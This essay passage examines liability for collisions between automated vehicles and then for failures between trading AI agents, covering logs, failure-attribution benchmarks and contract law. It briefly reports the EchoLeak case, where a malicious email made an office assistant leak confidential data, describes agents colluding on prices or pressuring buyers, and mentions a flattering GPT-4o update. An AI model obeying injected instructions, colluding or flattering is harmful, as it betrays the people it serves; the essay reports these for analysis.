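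Settling crashes by a fixed table of who pays saves money because insurers don't have to investigate the cause. If the rear vehicle's haulier always pays, hauliers have a strong reason to maintain the brakes on their following vehicles, but no insurer has a reason to find out whether a lost message between the vehicles caused the crash. Insurers could keep most of the saving and still find communication bugs if they settled every crash by the table, saved all the logs and investigated a random sample of crashes.

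An insurance expert told Wagner and colleagues about two arrangements that US federal law already allows. In a purchasing group, companies with similar risks buy insurance together. In a risk-retention group, they pay into a common fund and bear one another's losses. If 50 equal members shared the €600,000, each would pay €12,000, including the haulier with the worn brakes. The fund would therefore need to charge careless members more and investigate crashes to identify them.

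### Liability for the messages themselves

In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Harding, Powell and colleagues, 2014), NHTSA examined who might be liable if V2V warnings failed. The report describes the fears of a carmakers' consortium, which called the technology an "unprecedented challenge to risk management". A mobile-phone company can limit its liability in its contract with each customer, but under a compulsory V2V system, a driver would rely on messages from thousands of strangers with whom neither the driver nor the carmaker had any contract.

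The consortium wanted Congress to distribute or limit the liability. The report lists precedents, including a $200 million limit on passengers' claims from a single rail accident and the nuclear industry's shared insurance pools. NHTSA saw no need for such measures. It compared V2V warnings to the lane-departure and collision warnings already in cars, and reasoned that the driver was still responsible for avoiding a crash. A driver who ignored the road would have difficulty proving that an additional warning would have helped.

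Harding and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the operators of the certificate system, which would issue the digital certificates used to verify signed messages and withdraw them from misbehaving devices. NHTSA expected private companies to run the system under rules they agreed among themselves. Those rules could require each operator to carry insurance and set out how the operators would share liability. Terms of use could limit the operators' liability to participants.

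This reasoning applies poorly to a platoon. NHTSA was considering only warnings, and it said in a footnote that it would revisit the question of liability limits if it ever considered requiring systems that control the vehicle. When software brakes a truck in response to a message, no driver's decision comes between the two. An expert can calculate, as in the two-truck example, that the follower would have stopped 1.8 metres short if the message had arrived. That removes the difficulty of proof that NHTSA had relied on to keep the makers' liability small.

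Certificate operators would also face more liability. Suppose an operator mistakenly withdraws the certificate of a truck that is working properly, and the vehicle behind crashes because its software rejects the truck's genuine braking message. The operator's error was a cause of the crash, and terms of use that the hauliers accepted would not normally bind an injured motorist. An operator could also be at fault for leaving a certificate valid after repeated reports that the truck was sending false positions.

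If a roadside unit sent the bad message, the claim might be against a public authority. Wagner and colleagues explain that American governments are generally immune from such claims, but can lose that immunity if they knew equipment was faulty and did not repair it promptly. A haulier that notices a faulty unit should therefore report it in writing.

NHTSA proposed in January 2017 to require V2V in all new light vehicles. The proposal listed liability among the matters still to be settled before V2V could succeed (Federal Register, 2017). NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the emergence of a rival radio technology based on mobile phones and the communications regulator's decision to open 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for road transport to other users (Federal Register, 2023). The agency did not cite liability as a reason.

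The mandate would not have covered heavy trucks, but it would have created a large shared system with known operators and common rules. Without it, an American maker that fits a V2V radio can't argue that this federal rule required it to. Congress has not limited the maker's liability, so the ordinary law of negligence and product defects applies to a false message. Hauliers therefore have more reason to agree by contract how to divide the loss.

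### Shared records and what they can prove

Every method that depends on who failed needs records that both sides accept. The blockchain that Oham and colleagues propose would record dealings between companies, such as a manufacturer's instruction to install an update and the vehicle's confirmation that it did so. In the truck crash, a maintenance report might show that a technician had warned the follower's haulier about the brakes. Such records are valuable for dividing a loss by fault because they show what a company knew before the crash.

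The proposal restricts access by splitting the records into two parts. The vehicle, its manufacturer, its insurer and its service technician share the routine records. After a collision, insurers and manufacturers pass the relevant data to a second part, which they share with the transport authority, the police and the courts. Competing hauliers would not have to reveal their daily operations to each other, which makes the proposal more realistic for platoons.

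A blockchain protects only what someone enters, so it would preserve a false record and would lack any unfavorable test result that a company left out. It also cannot show whether an ignored update would have prevented the crash. Determining that requires the same what-if test that would be needed with any other evidence.

Oham and colleagues also suggest using a vehicle's history to judge a collision, so a driver who often brakes hard might take the blame. That would be unfair without further evidence, because a lead vehicle that often brakes too hard may still have braked for a deer this time. Its history is more relevant to the fault of the following vehicle's maker, which should have allowed for it when setting the gap.

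Their list of liable parties covers a vehicle's manufacturer, software provider, service technician and owner, but has no separate category for two sound designs that conflict. A shared record could expose such a conflict if it stored what each truck's software assumed about the other, for example that silence from the other truck means it is holding a steady speed. Manufacturers could record these assumptions whenever they approved a new partner or update. An ordinary database held by a neutral party would work nearly as well as a blockchain.

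### When one company owns both cars

A collision between two cars of the same operator can leave no loss to divide. A federal crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page describes two Waymo cars that hit each other in a parking lot while both were driving themselves. Nobody reported an injury and no airbags deployed, but both cars had to be towed. The report may concern a collision at Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport on 30 July 2025. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Crash at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* says both of those cars were empty and moving slowly. In San Francisco that December, two of the three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street also appeared to touch.

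Waymo still has reasons to find the cause of such collisions. It bears the whole cost, whichever car was at fault, so it has the incentive that Shavell's proposal would give to both sides of a collision. Its cars also share software, so a flaw that dents two empty cars in a parking lot could injure someone elsewhere. If a part was defective, Waymo may be able to recover money from the supplier. After the airport collision, Waymo said it was investigating and would provide updates, according to LatestLY.

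When Waymo owns both cars and nobody is hurt, there is no opposing party, so Waymo decides how far to investigate and how much to publish. In a dispute between two hauliers, each side's experts look for what the other side missed, and a court can order both to disclose their logs. If a passenger were injured in a crash between two Waymo cars, a lawsuit could force the company to produce its records.

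The regulator is the main outsider with a continuing interest. In 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, looking for common features in collisions with stationary and nearly stationary objects and vehicles. It closed the inquiry in July 2025, after Waymo recalled and updated its software. Such an inquiry can find a pattern that no single claim would reveal, but a regulator is unlikely to investigate one slow contact between two empty cars in the same depth. Federal rules could address this by requiring operators to report the cause of any collision between their own cars once they know it.

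Two Waymos also collided in a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, but for a different reason. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, both were standing at an intersection when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. Waymo said that the impact pushed that car into the next lane, where it struck the second Waymo, and that it also struck the vehicle behind it. Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that three people were injured, one of them with life-threatening injuries. Police said that speed may have been a factor and were still investigating.

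On that account, the contact between the Waymos resulted from the first impact and is not evidence of how the two cars' software worked together. The losses must still be divided among a human driver, Waymo, the owner of the fourth vehicle and their insurers. In Arizona, each party generally pays only for its own share of the fault, and a driver may carry as little as $25,000 of cover for each injured person. A badly hurt passenger would therefore have reason to ask whether Waymo could have done anything differently, and Waymo would want to produce the footage showing that its cars were standing still.

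## Using the same steps for AI agents that work together

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes other agents. Suppose a bakery tells its purchasing agent to buy 5,000 paper bags printed with its name, at 3 cents each. The purchasing agent orders "5,000 bags" from a printing firm's sales agent, which handles stock in boxes of 1,000. The sales agent enters 5,000 boxes and confirms the order for €150,000 instead of €150. The purchasing agent checks the design, price per bag and delivery date, which are all correct, and accepts without checking the total. The printer makes five million bags that no other customer can use, and the bakery faces bankruptcy.

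If the sales agent had entered the right quantity, or the purchasing agent had checked the total, the order would not have gone through. Similarly, the truck crash required both a lost message and worn brakes.

### Listing the failures

Much of the list for platoons carries over. An agent can send a false message, misread a correct one or hand a decision to a person too late, and an outsider can interfere. But the trucks in a platoon have the same interest in not crashing, whereas a buyer and a seller want different things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, therefore sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve:

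| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible aims fail to work together | The sales agent enters boxes instead of bags |
| Conflict | Agents with different aims harm each other's interests | The sales agent presses the bakery to buy stock it does not need |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate at someone else's expense | Two printers' agents keep prices high |

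Collusion has no obvious counterpart in a platoon. One of the report's case studies is pricing software at German petrol stations. The victims of collusion there would be motorists who never dealt with the software's makers.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from the study of human error in aviation to analyse failures inside one agent. The method covers problems in the agent's design and training, problems in its surroundings, such as an unclear task or a broken tool, and errors in handling the task. The sales agent might have overlooked the word "bags", noticed it but assumed it meant boxes, or understood it and filled in the order form wrongly. Each of these errors needs a different repair, and different companies may be responsible for them.

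An investigator should examine the system around the agents as well as the agents themselves. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises a study that identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems. Poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame. If the printer's order form had one box for quantity and no place for the unit, the form may be the better thing to blame.

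### Securing the logs

An agent's log can hold much more than a crash recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed and braking. Ezell and colleagues want the log to cover everything that goes into and comes out of each part of the agent: its instructions, the messages and web pages it received, its written reasoning, its actions and its tools' responses. They also want investigators to have the exact version of the model, a history of changes to the system and details of the tools, such as what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

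The bakery may hold little of this. The model's developer may have the prompts and answers, the company that sold the purchasing software may have the records of its own code, and the printer has its side of the conversation. The records may not last long either. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If the bakery notices the mistake only when an invoice arrives six weeks later, the developer's copy could be gone. As with vehicles, the bakery should ask every company involved to preserve its records on the day it discovers the problem.

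Many countries set a legal minimum for crash recorders, but Ezell and colleagues found that thorough logging of AI agents depended largely on developers' goodwill. They also found no secure system for sharing sensitive incident data between organisations. They propose that incident reports contain the less sensitive facts, while developers keep the full logs and provide them to investigators on request. This division suits a commercial dispute because the bakery's log might reveal the highest price it was willing to pay, which the printer should not see. A neutral expert could read both logs in full.

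Their example of what happens without such access is EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public notices don't explain why the assistant followed the email's instructions, so outsiders can't judge how complete the fix was.

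The investigator also needs to know whose agent sent a message. A truck has a number plate and its V2V messages have a certificate, but an agent may have only an email address or an account. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and other researchers, proposed identifiers for agents. An identifier for the sales agent could lead the investigator to the firm that runs it, and possibly to the model and version it uses. It would not show that the firm had allowed the agent to make a particular deal, so a purchasing agent would need separate proof of its spending limit.

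### Matching logs without a collision

Investigators can align two agents' logs by the messages they exchanged, rather than by an impact as with vehicles, because each message should appear in both logs with the same wording. Matching these copies is often sufficient to establish the sequence of events. If the agents take turns, the confirmation must come after the order and before the acceptance, even if the firms' clocks differ by a minute. Clocks matter more when agents do several things at once, such as when the purchasing agent is negotiating with three printers and one changes its price during the talks.

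Physical limits can expose a false vehicle record, such as one that shows a truck stopping from 80 km/h in 5 metres. A text log has no such limits, so the investigator has to rely on outsiders' records, such as the bank's payment data or the email provider's copy of the order, and on physical traces, such as the printer's paper deliveries.

An agent's written reasoning can suggest why it made a decision. If the sales agent wrote "customer orders in boxes", for example, that would be a useful lead. But Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so it deserves less trust than the record of what the agent did.

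The log must also distinguish the start of a failure from its later effects. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests whether agents' records are good enough for this. In the bakery's case, the failure began when the sales agent entered boxes. It first became visible in the €150,000 total, and the huge pile of bags was a late symptom. A log that contained only the final order would show the symptom but not its origin, so each firm could blame the other.

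### Experiments on finding the agent that failed

Researchers have tested whether a language model can read such a log and name the agent at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began this line of work with a collection called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. One system, Magentic-One, was designed by hand, and an algorithm assembled the others. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers and settled these by discussion.

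Their definition is close to the but-for test. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent, with 53.5 per cent correct. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was correct only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 12 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost no correct steps.

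The methods did better on groups of failures than on individual ones. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made decisive errors, despite many wrong answers in individual cases. A regulator or insurer could therefore use such a tool to look for a faulty product, even if it is too unreliable to decide a single claim.

### How far the results moved in 2026

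Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failure, a web agent correctly retrieved a table of films, but another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, so the final answer was five films instead of six. Tracing the error through this map led to the agent that misread the table, not the one that retrieved it or the one that gave the answer.

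Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, let a model build such a map and then explore it, checking the original log as it goes. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the result through the points where one agent handed work to another. The table compares results on Who&When, and for each 2026 study it uses the model that named the right agent most often:

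| Study | Model reading the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 47% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

The percentages for Bakish and colleagues combine their results for the two parts of the collection. The 2025 row gives the hand-designed system as much weight as all the others together. Counting every failure equally would raise that row's step figure only to between 16 and 17 per cent, so the weighting does not explain the improvement.

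The improvement comes from both better models and better methods. When both used GLM-5.2, the new method found 52.7 per cent of the steps, while the best of the three 2025 methods found 31.5 per cent.

Finding the fault in longer logs remains difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. Its best method found the exact step 24.1 per cent of the time and the responsible agent 51.1 per cent of the time. Always naming the agent most often at fault in that type of task would have been right 40.3 per cent of the time. In November, Luo and colleagues found the exact step 23.6 per cent of the time on the same collection, using a different model. An agent that manages a company's purchasing for weeks would produce much longer logs.

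Some higher scores come from artificial failures, but scores on natural failures are a much better guide to a real dispute. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro collection has 12,326 artificial failures. Its makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed, so the faulty step is known. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found 80.9 per cent of the faulty steps in one part of that collection, but only 54.0 and 31.0 per cent in the two parts of Who&When, where the failures arose naturally. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) suggests one reason. In runs from one of the systems, no written reasoning followed the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time.

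### Why experts disagree about the answer

Human experts often disagree too. In *LongRCA Bench*, two people who independently marked the same failure chose the same agent 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark 289 logs, and the experts disagreed about the step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of how the agents should have done the task, and argue that several answers can be valid. They rank each step by how many experts blamed it instead of forcing the experts to agree.

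Even the definition can change who is at fault. Under the Who&When rule, the printer's sales agent failed, because its wrong quantity was the earliest decisive error in the bakery's order. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead blames a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it, because the system could still have recovered. Under that rule, the bakery's purchasing agent failed if its job was to check the total. Two experts could agree on every fact and still name different firms, so a court should ask which definition an expert or a program used.

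Missing records make it harder to assign fault. Chen and colleagues gathered 220 failures with complete logs, including everything each agent received. Their best method for reading these logs identified the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. The bakery would start between these two conditions, with full records of its own agent but only the messages from the printer's, so it has good reason to obtain both logs before asking any program or expert who was at fault.

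Guo and colleagues examine the handovers between agents, which suits a dispute between two firms. At each handover, their software checks whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully and within the task's requirements. This separates an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. Adding these checks to a map of information flow improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. In natural failures, however, a flagged decision was the decisive one just 11.9 per cent of the time, so a suspicious handover is only a lead.

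The agents in these experiments worked alone or in teams with a shared task. None of the experiments tested agents acting for a buyer and a seller who each wanted to blame the other. Given the error rates, it is sensible to follow the rule in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that software may suggest the likely cause, but a named person must make any decision that assigns responsibility to an organisation.

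### Replaying the order

An investigator can test a cause by rerunning the agents with one step changed, as with a simulated crash. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same message may lead to a different reply. Ezell and colleagues note that a faithful replay needs the same model version, settings and surrounding software. By the time of the investigation, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and the websites and prices the agents consulted may have changed.

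The investigator should repeat the test and report how often the loss is prevented. Suppose the investigator replaces the purchasing agent's acceptance with the question "Is the total correct?" and runs the printer's agent 100 times from that point. If it corrects the order in 70 runs, checking the total would probably have prevented the loss. The estimated probability is 70 per cent, with a likely range of about 61 to 79 per cent.

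Repeated runs also help investigators judge fault. If the sales agent confuses bags and boxes in a third of all replays, ordinary testing should have revealed the problem. If it does so once in 10,000 replays, the developer has a better excuse for missing it, even though the log still proves that it happened.

Replaying helps only a little in finding the cause. Chen and colleagues had a program choose likely errors and rerun the system from those points with changes. This raised its accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and hardly changed its accuracy in identifying the agent at fault.

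### Errors that copies share

Two firms may unknowingly use the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents that share a model or tools may fail in the same way at the same time. One agent's checks then give less protection against another's mistakes.

Suppose each agent overlooks a confusion of units in one order out of 100. If their errors are independent, both overlook it in one order out of 10,000:

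0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

If the agents are copies that always overlook the same cases, both fail in one order out of 100. Over 100,000 orders, that is about 1,000 bad orders, compared with about 10 if the agents failed independently. The number for real systems would probably be in between, because the two firms give their agents different instructions and tools.

When both firms' agents use the same model, the investigator also has to consider the company that developed it. Each firm might reasonably have expected the other's agent to notice a mistake. The investigator can replace one agent's model with a different one and repeat the order many times. If the errors mostly disappear, the shared model was probably part of the cause. It would also be wise to analyse the logs with a different model, since the agents' own model could overlook the same error.

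### Failures that need two agents

Suppose the purchasing agent had written only "5,000". All its previous suppliers counted single items, while all the printer's previous customers counted boxes. Each agent followed a convention that had always worked, as the brake unit and the cruise control did in the US platooning trial. Testing either agent with its usual partners would not have revealed the conflict. Vehicle messages avoid this problem because a published standard fixes the unit of every value. Firms could adopt a similar standard for orders, but agents that negotiate in ordinary language will always be at some risk of misunderstanding each other.

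Experiments confirm that combined errors are dangerous, but they do not isolate this kind of conflict. *VERSE* (2026) inserted faults into records of successfully completed tasks and let the agents continue. Two faults together changed the outcome in 81.0 per cent of runs, more often than either fault did alone, but this would be expected even if their effects simply added up. A sharper test would combine choices that are harmless separately and count how often they fail together.

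In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together, as Ezell and colleagues recount. OpenAI could give only this tentative explanation even though it had all the records, and two firms that each held half the evidence would find it harder to explain a failure their agents caused together.

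### What a careful agent would do

AI agents have no equivalent of the highway code for trading. Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard in *Acting with AI*, with four parts: checking constraints, being open about uncertainty, keeping track of the actual situation and keeping a log that investigators could use. For the purchasing agent, this might mean comparing the total with the bakery's budget, asking when a quantity is unclear and looking at how many bags the bakery normally uses. The standard is sensible, but a court would still have to decide how much checking is enough.

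Comparing the agents to a human works better here than it did for platoons, because a careful purchasing clerk would have questioned a bill a thousand times too high. The agents also had time to ask, since they didn't have to react within half a second. The comparison becomes less useful if an agent places thousands of small orders an hour, which no clerk could do.

The standard applies to the agent's behaviour, but the people and companies behind it would be responsible for any breach. The bakery may have been careless in giving its agent no spending limit. The company that sold the agent may have advertised it as suitable for unsupervised purchasing without testing whether it checked totals. The printer could have required a person to approve any first order above a certain size.

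### The law that already applies

After a road crash, the law focuses mainly on the injured outsider, but the bakery chose to deal with the printer, so their dispute starts with contract law. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The bakery therefore can't avoid the contract just because nobody there saw the order.

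It could argue that the order was a mistake. Many legal systems release a party from a contract if the other side knew of a serious mistake, and some also do so if the other side should have known. When software makes the deal, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. The programs always gave the same response to the same input, so the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing them. That approach is hard to apply to a sales agent built on a language model, since no programmer decided how it would read "5,000 bags".

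The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) would give the bakery a clearer argument. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the party relying on it knew or should have known this. A printer might well be expected to know that a small bakery does not want five million bags. But a model law has no legal force until a country adopts it.

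These rules tend to be all or nothing. Suppose the printer spent €100,000 printing the bags. The bakery owes €150,000 if the contract stands, but the printer may lose the €100,000 if it doesn't. Traffic law can divide a loss by cause or fault, but here dividing it may require a settlement or a separate claim for carelessness. If the bakery settled for €60,000, it would pay less than if it lost in court, and the printer would still recover most of its cost.

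Product liability law is of little use to the bakery. The new European directive compensates only natural persons, so a company that lost money on a bad order cannot use it. American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses. The bakery would have to rely on its contract with the company that supplied the purchasing agent, and software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to a modest sum. If the agents had ordered a dangerous chemical that injured a worker, product liability and ordinary negligence would matter much more.

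### Proposals for harm by several agents

Yao would first look at how independently the agent acted. If it was only a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply. If a person and the agent planned the task together, the law on independent contractors and professional advice is a better guide. If the agent drifted from its task, Yao turns to strict product liability and the rules under which employers are often not liable for employees who leave their duties to pursue something else. The log would show where the agent departed from what its user had authorised.

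The approach has the advantage of using law that judges already know. But it was designed mainly for a person working with one agent, and the bakery's loss depends on two. The purchasing agent stayed within its task but did it badly, and the sales agent acted for someone else. A court would have to apply the analysis to each agent and then decide how to combine the results.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without first deciding which employee was at fault. This would work well for a team of agents that one firm runs. It fits the bakery and the printer poorly because they have separate finances and opposing interests. Truck makers could raise the same objection to common-enterprise liability.

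Another possibility is to take away a developer's gains. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to use the law of unjust enrichment, under which a court can order a company to give up profits it made unfairly at others' expense. This might discourage a developer from selling a sales agent that routinely inflates orders. It would do less to prevent rare mistakes, from which the developer earns almost nothing.

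*Operational Agency* (2026) discusses platforms where large numbers of agents interact. If an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, the harm may not be traceable to any one person's choices. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that courts will often have to settle for a compromise based on what each agent was meant to do. A rule modelled on German keeper liability would serve outsiders better. It could make the firm that runs an agent liable to them, and leave the firm to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

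### Are vehicles a good model?

Automated vehicles are a good model for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that may buy only packaging, from approved suppliers and for at most €1,000 an order, resembles a truck that may drive itself only on motorways. The agent's developer can test it against a manageable list of situations, and an investigator can check whether it stayed within its limits. Firms could agree on the equivalent of traffic rules, such as stating a unit with every quantity and requiring a person to confirm unusual totals.

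Compulsory insurance could also apply to AI agents. An insurer can use an agent's spending limit to estimate how much one order can cost, much as a vehicle's type and use help to predict the cost of a crash. The firm that runs the agent profits from it and chooses its limits, as a haulier does with a truck, so it is a natural party to insure.

The comparison is much weaker for a general agent that orders bags, answers customers and changes the company's software. Nobody can list all the situations it may meet, and no agreed standard of conduct covers such a mixture of work. A new truck needs official approval and a number plate to use the road, but a firm can generally put an ordinary business agent to work without a licence and start a thousand copies the same day. Those copies can repeat a mistake in many places before anybody notices, whereas a crash happens in one place. *A Criminology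 of Machines* (2025) adds that outsiders may understand neither the individual agents nor the behaviour that emerges when they interact.

Insurers would also struggle to price this insurance. They have records of millions of road crashes, whereas *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Without a spending limit, an insurer could not estimate the largest possible loss.

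The firms that use agents can therefore partly decide how well the vehicle model fits. A printing firm could accept orders only from agents that have an identified owner, a stated spending limit and insurance. Its customers would then have a commercial reason to restrict their agents, even if no law required it.
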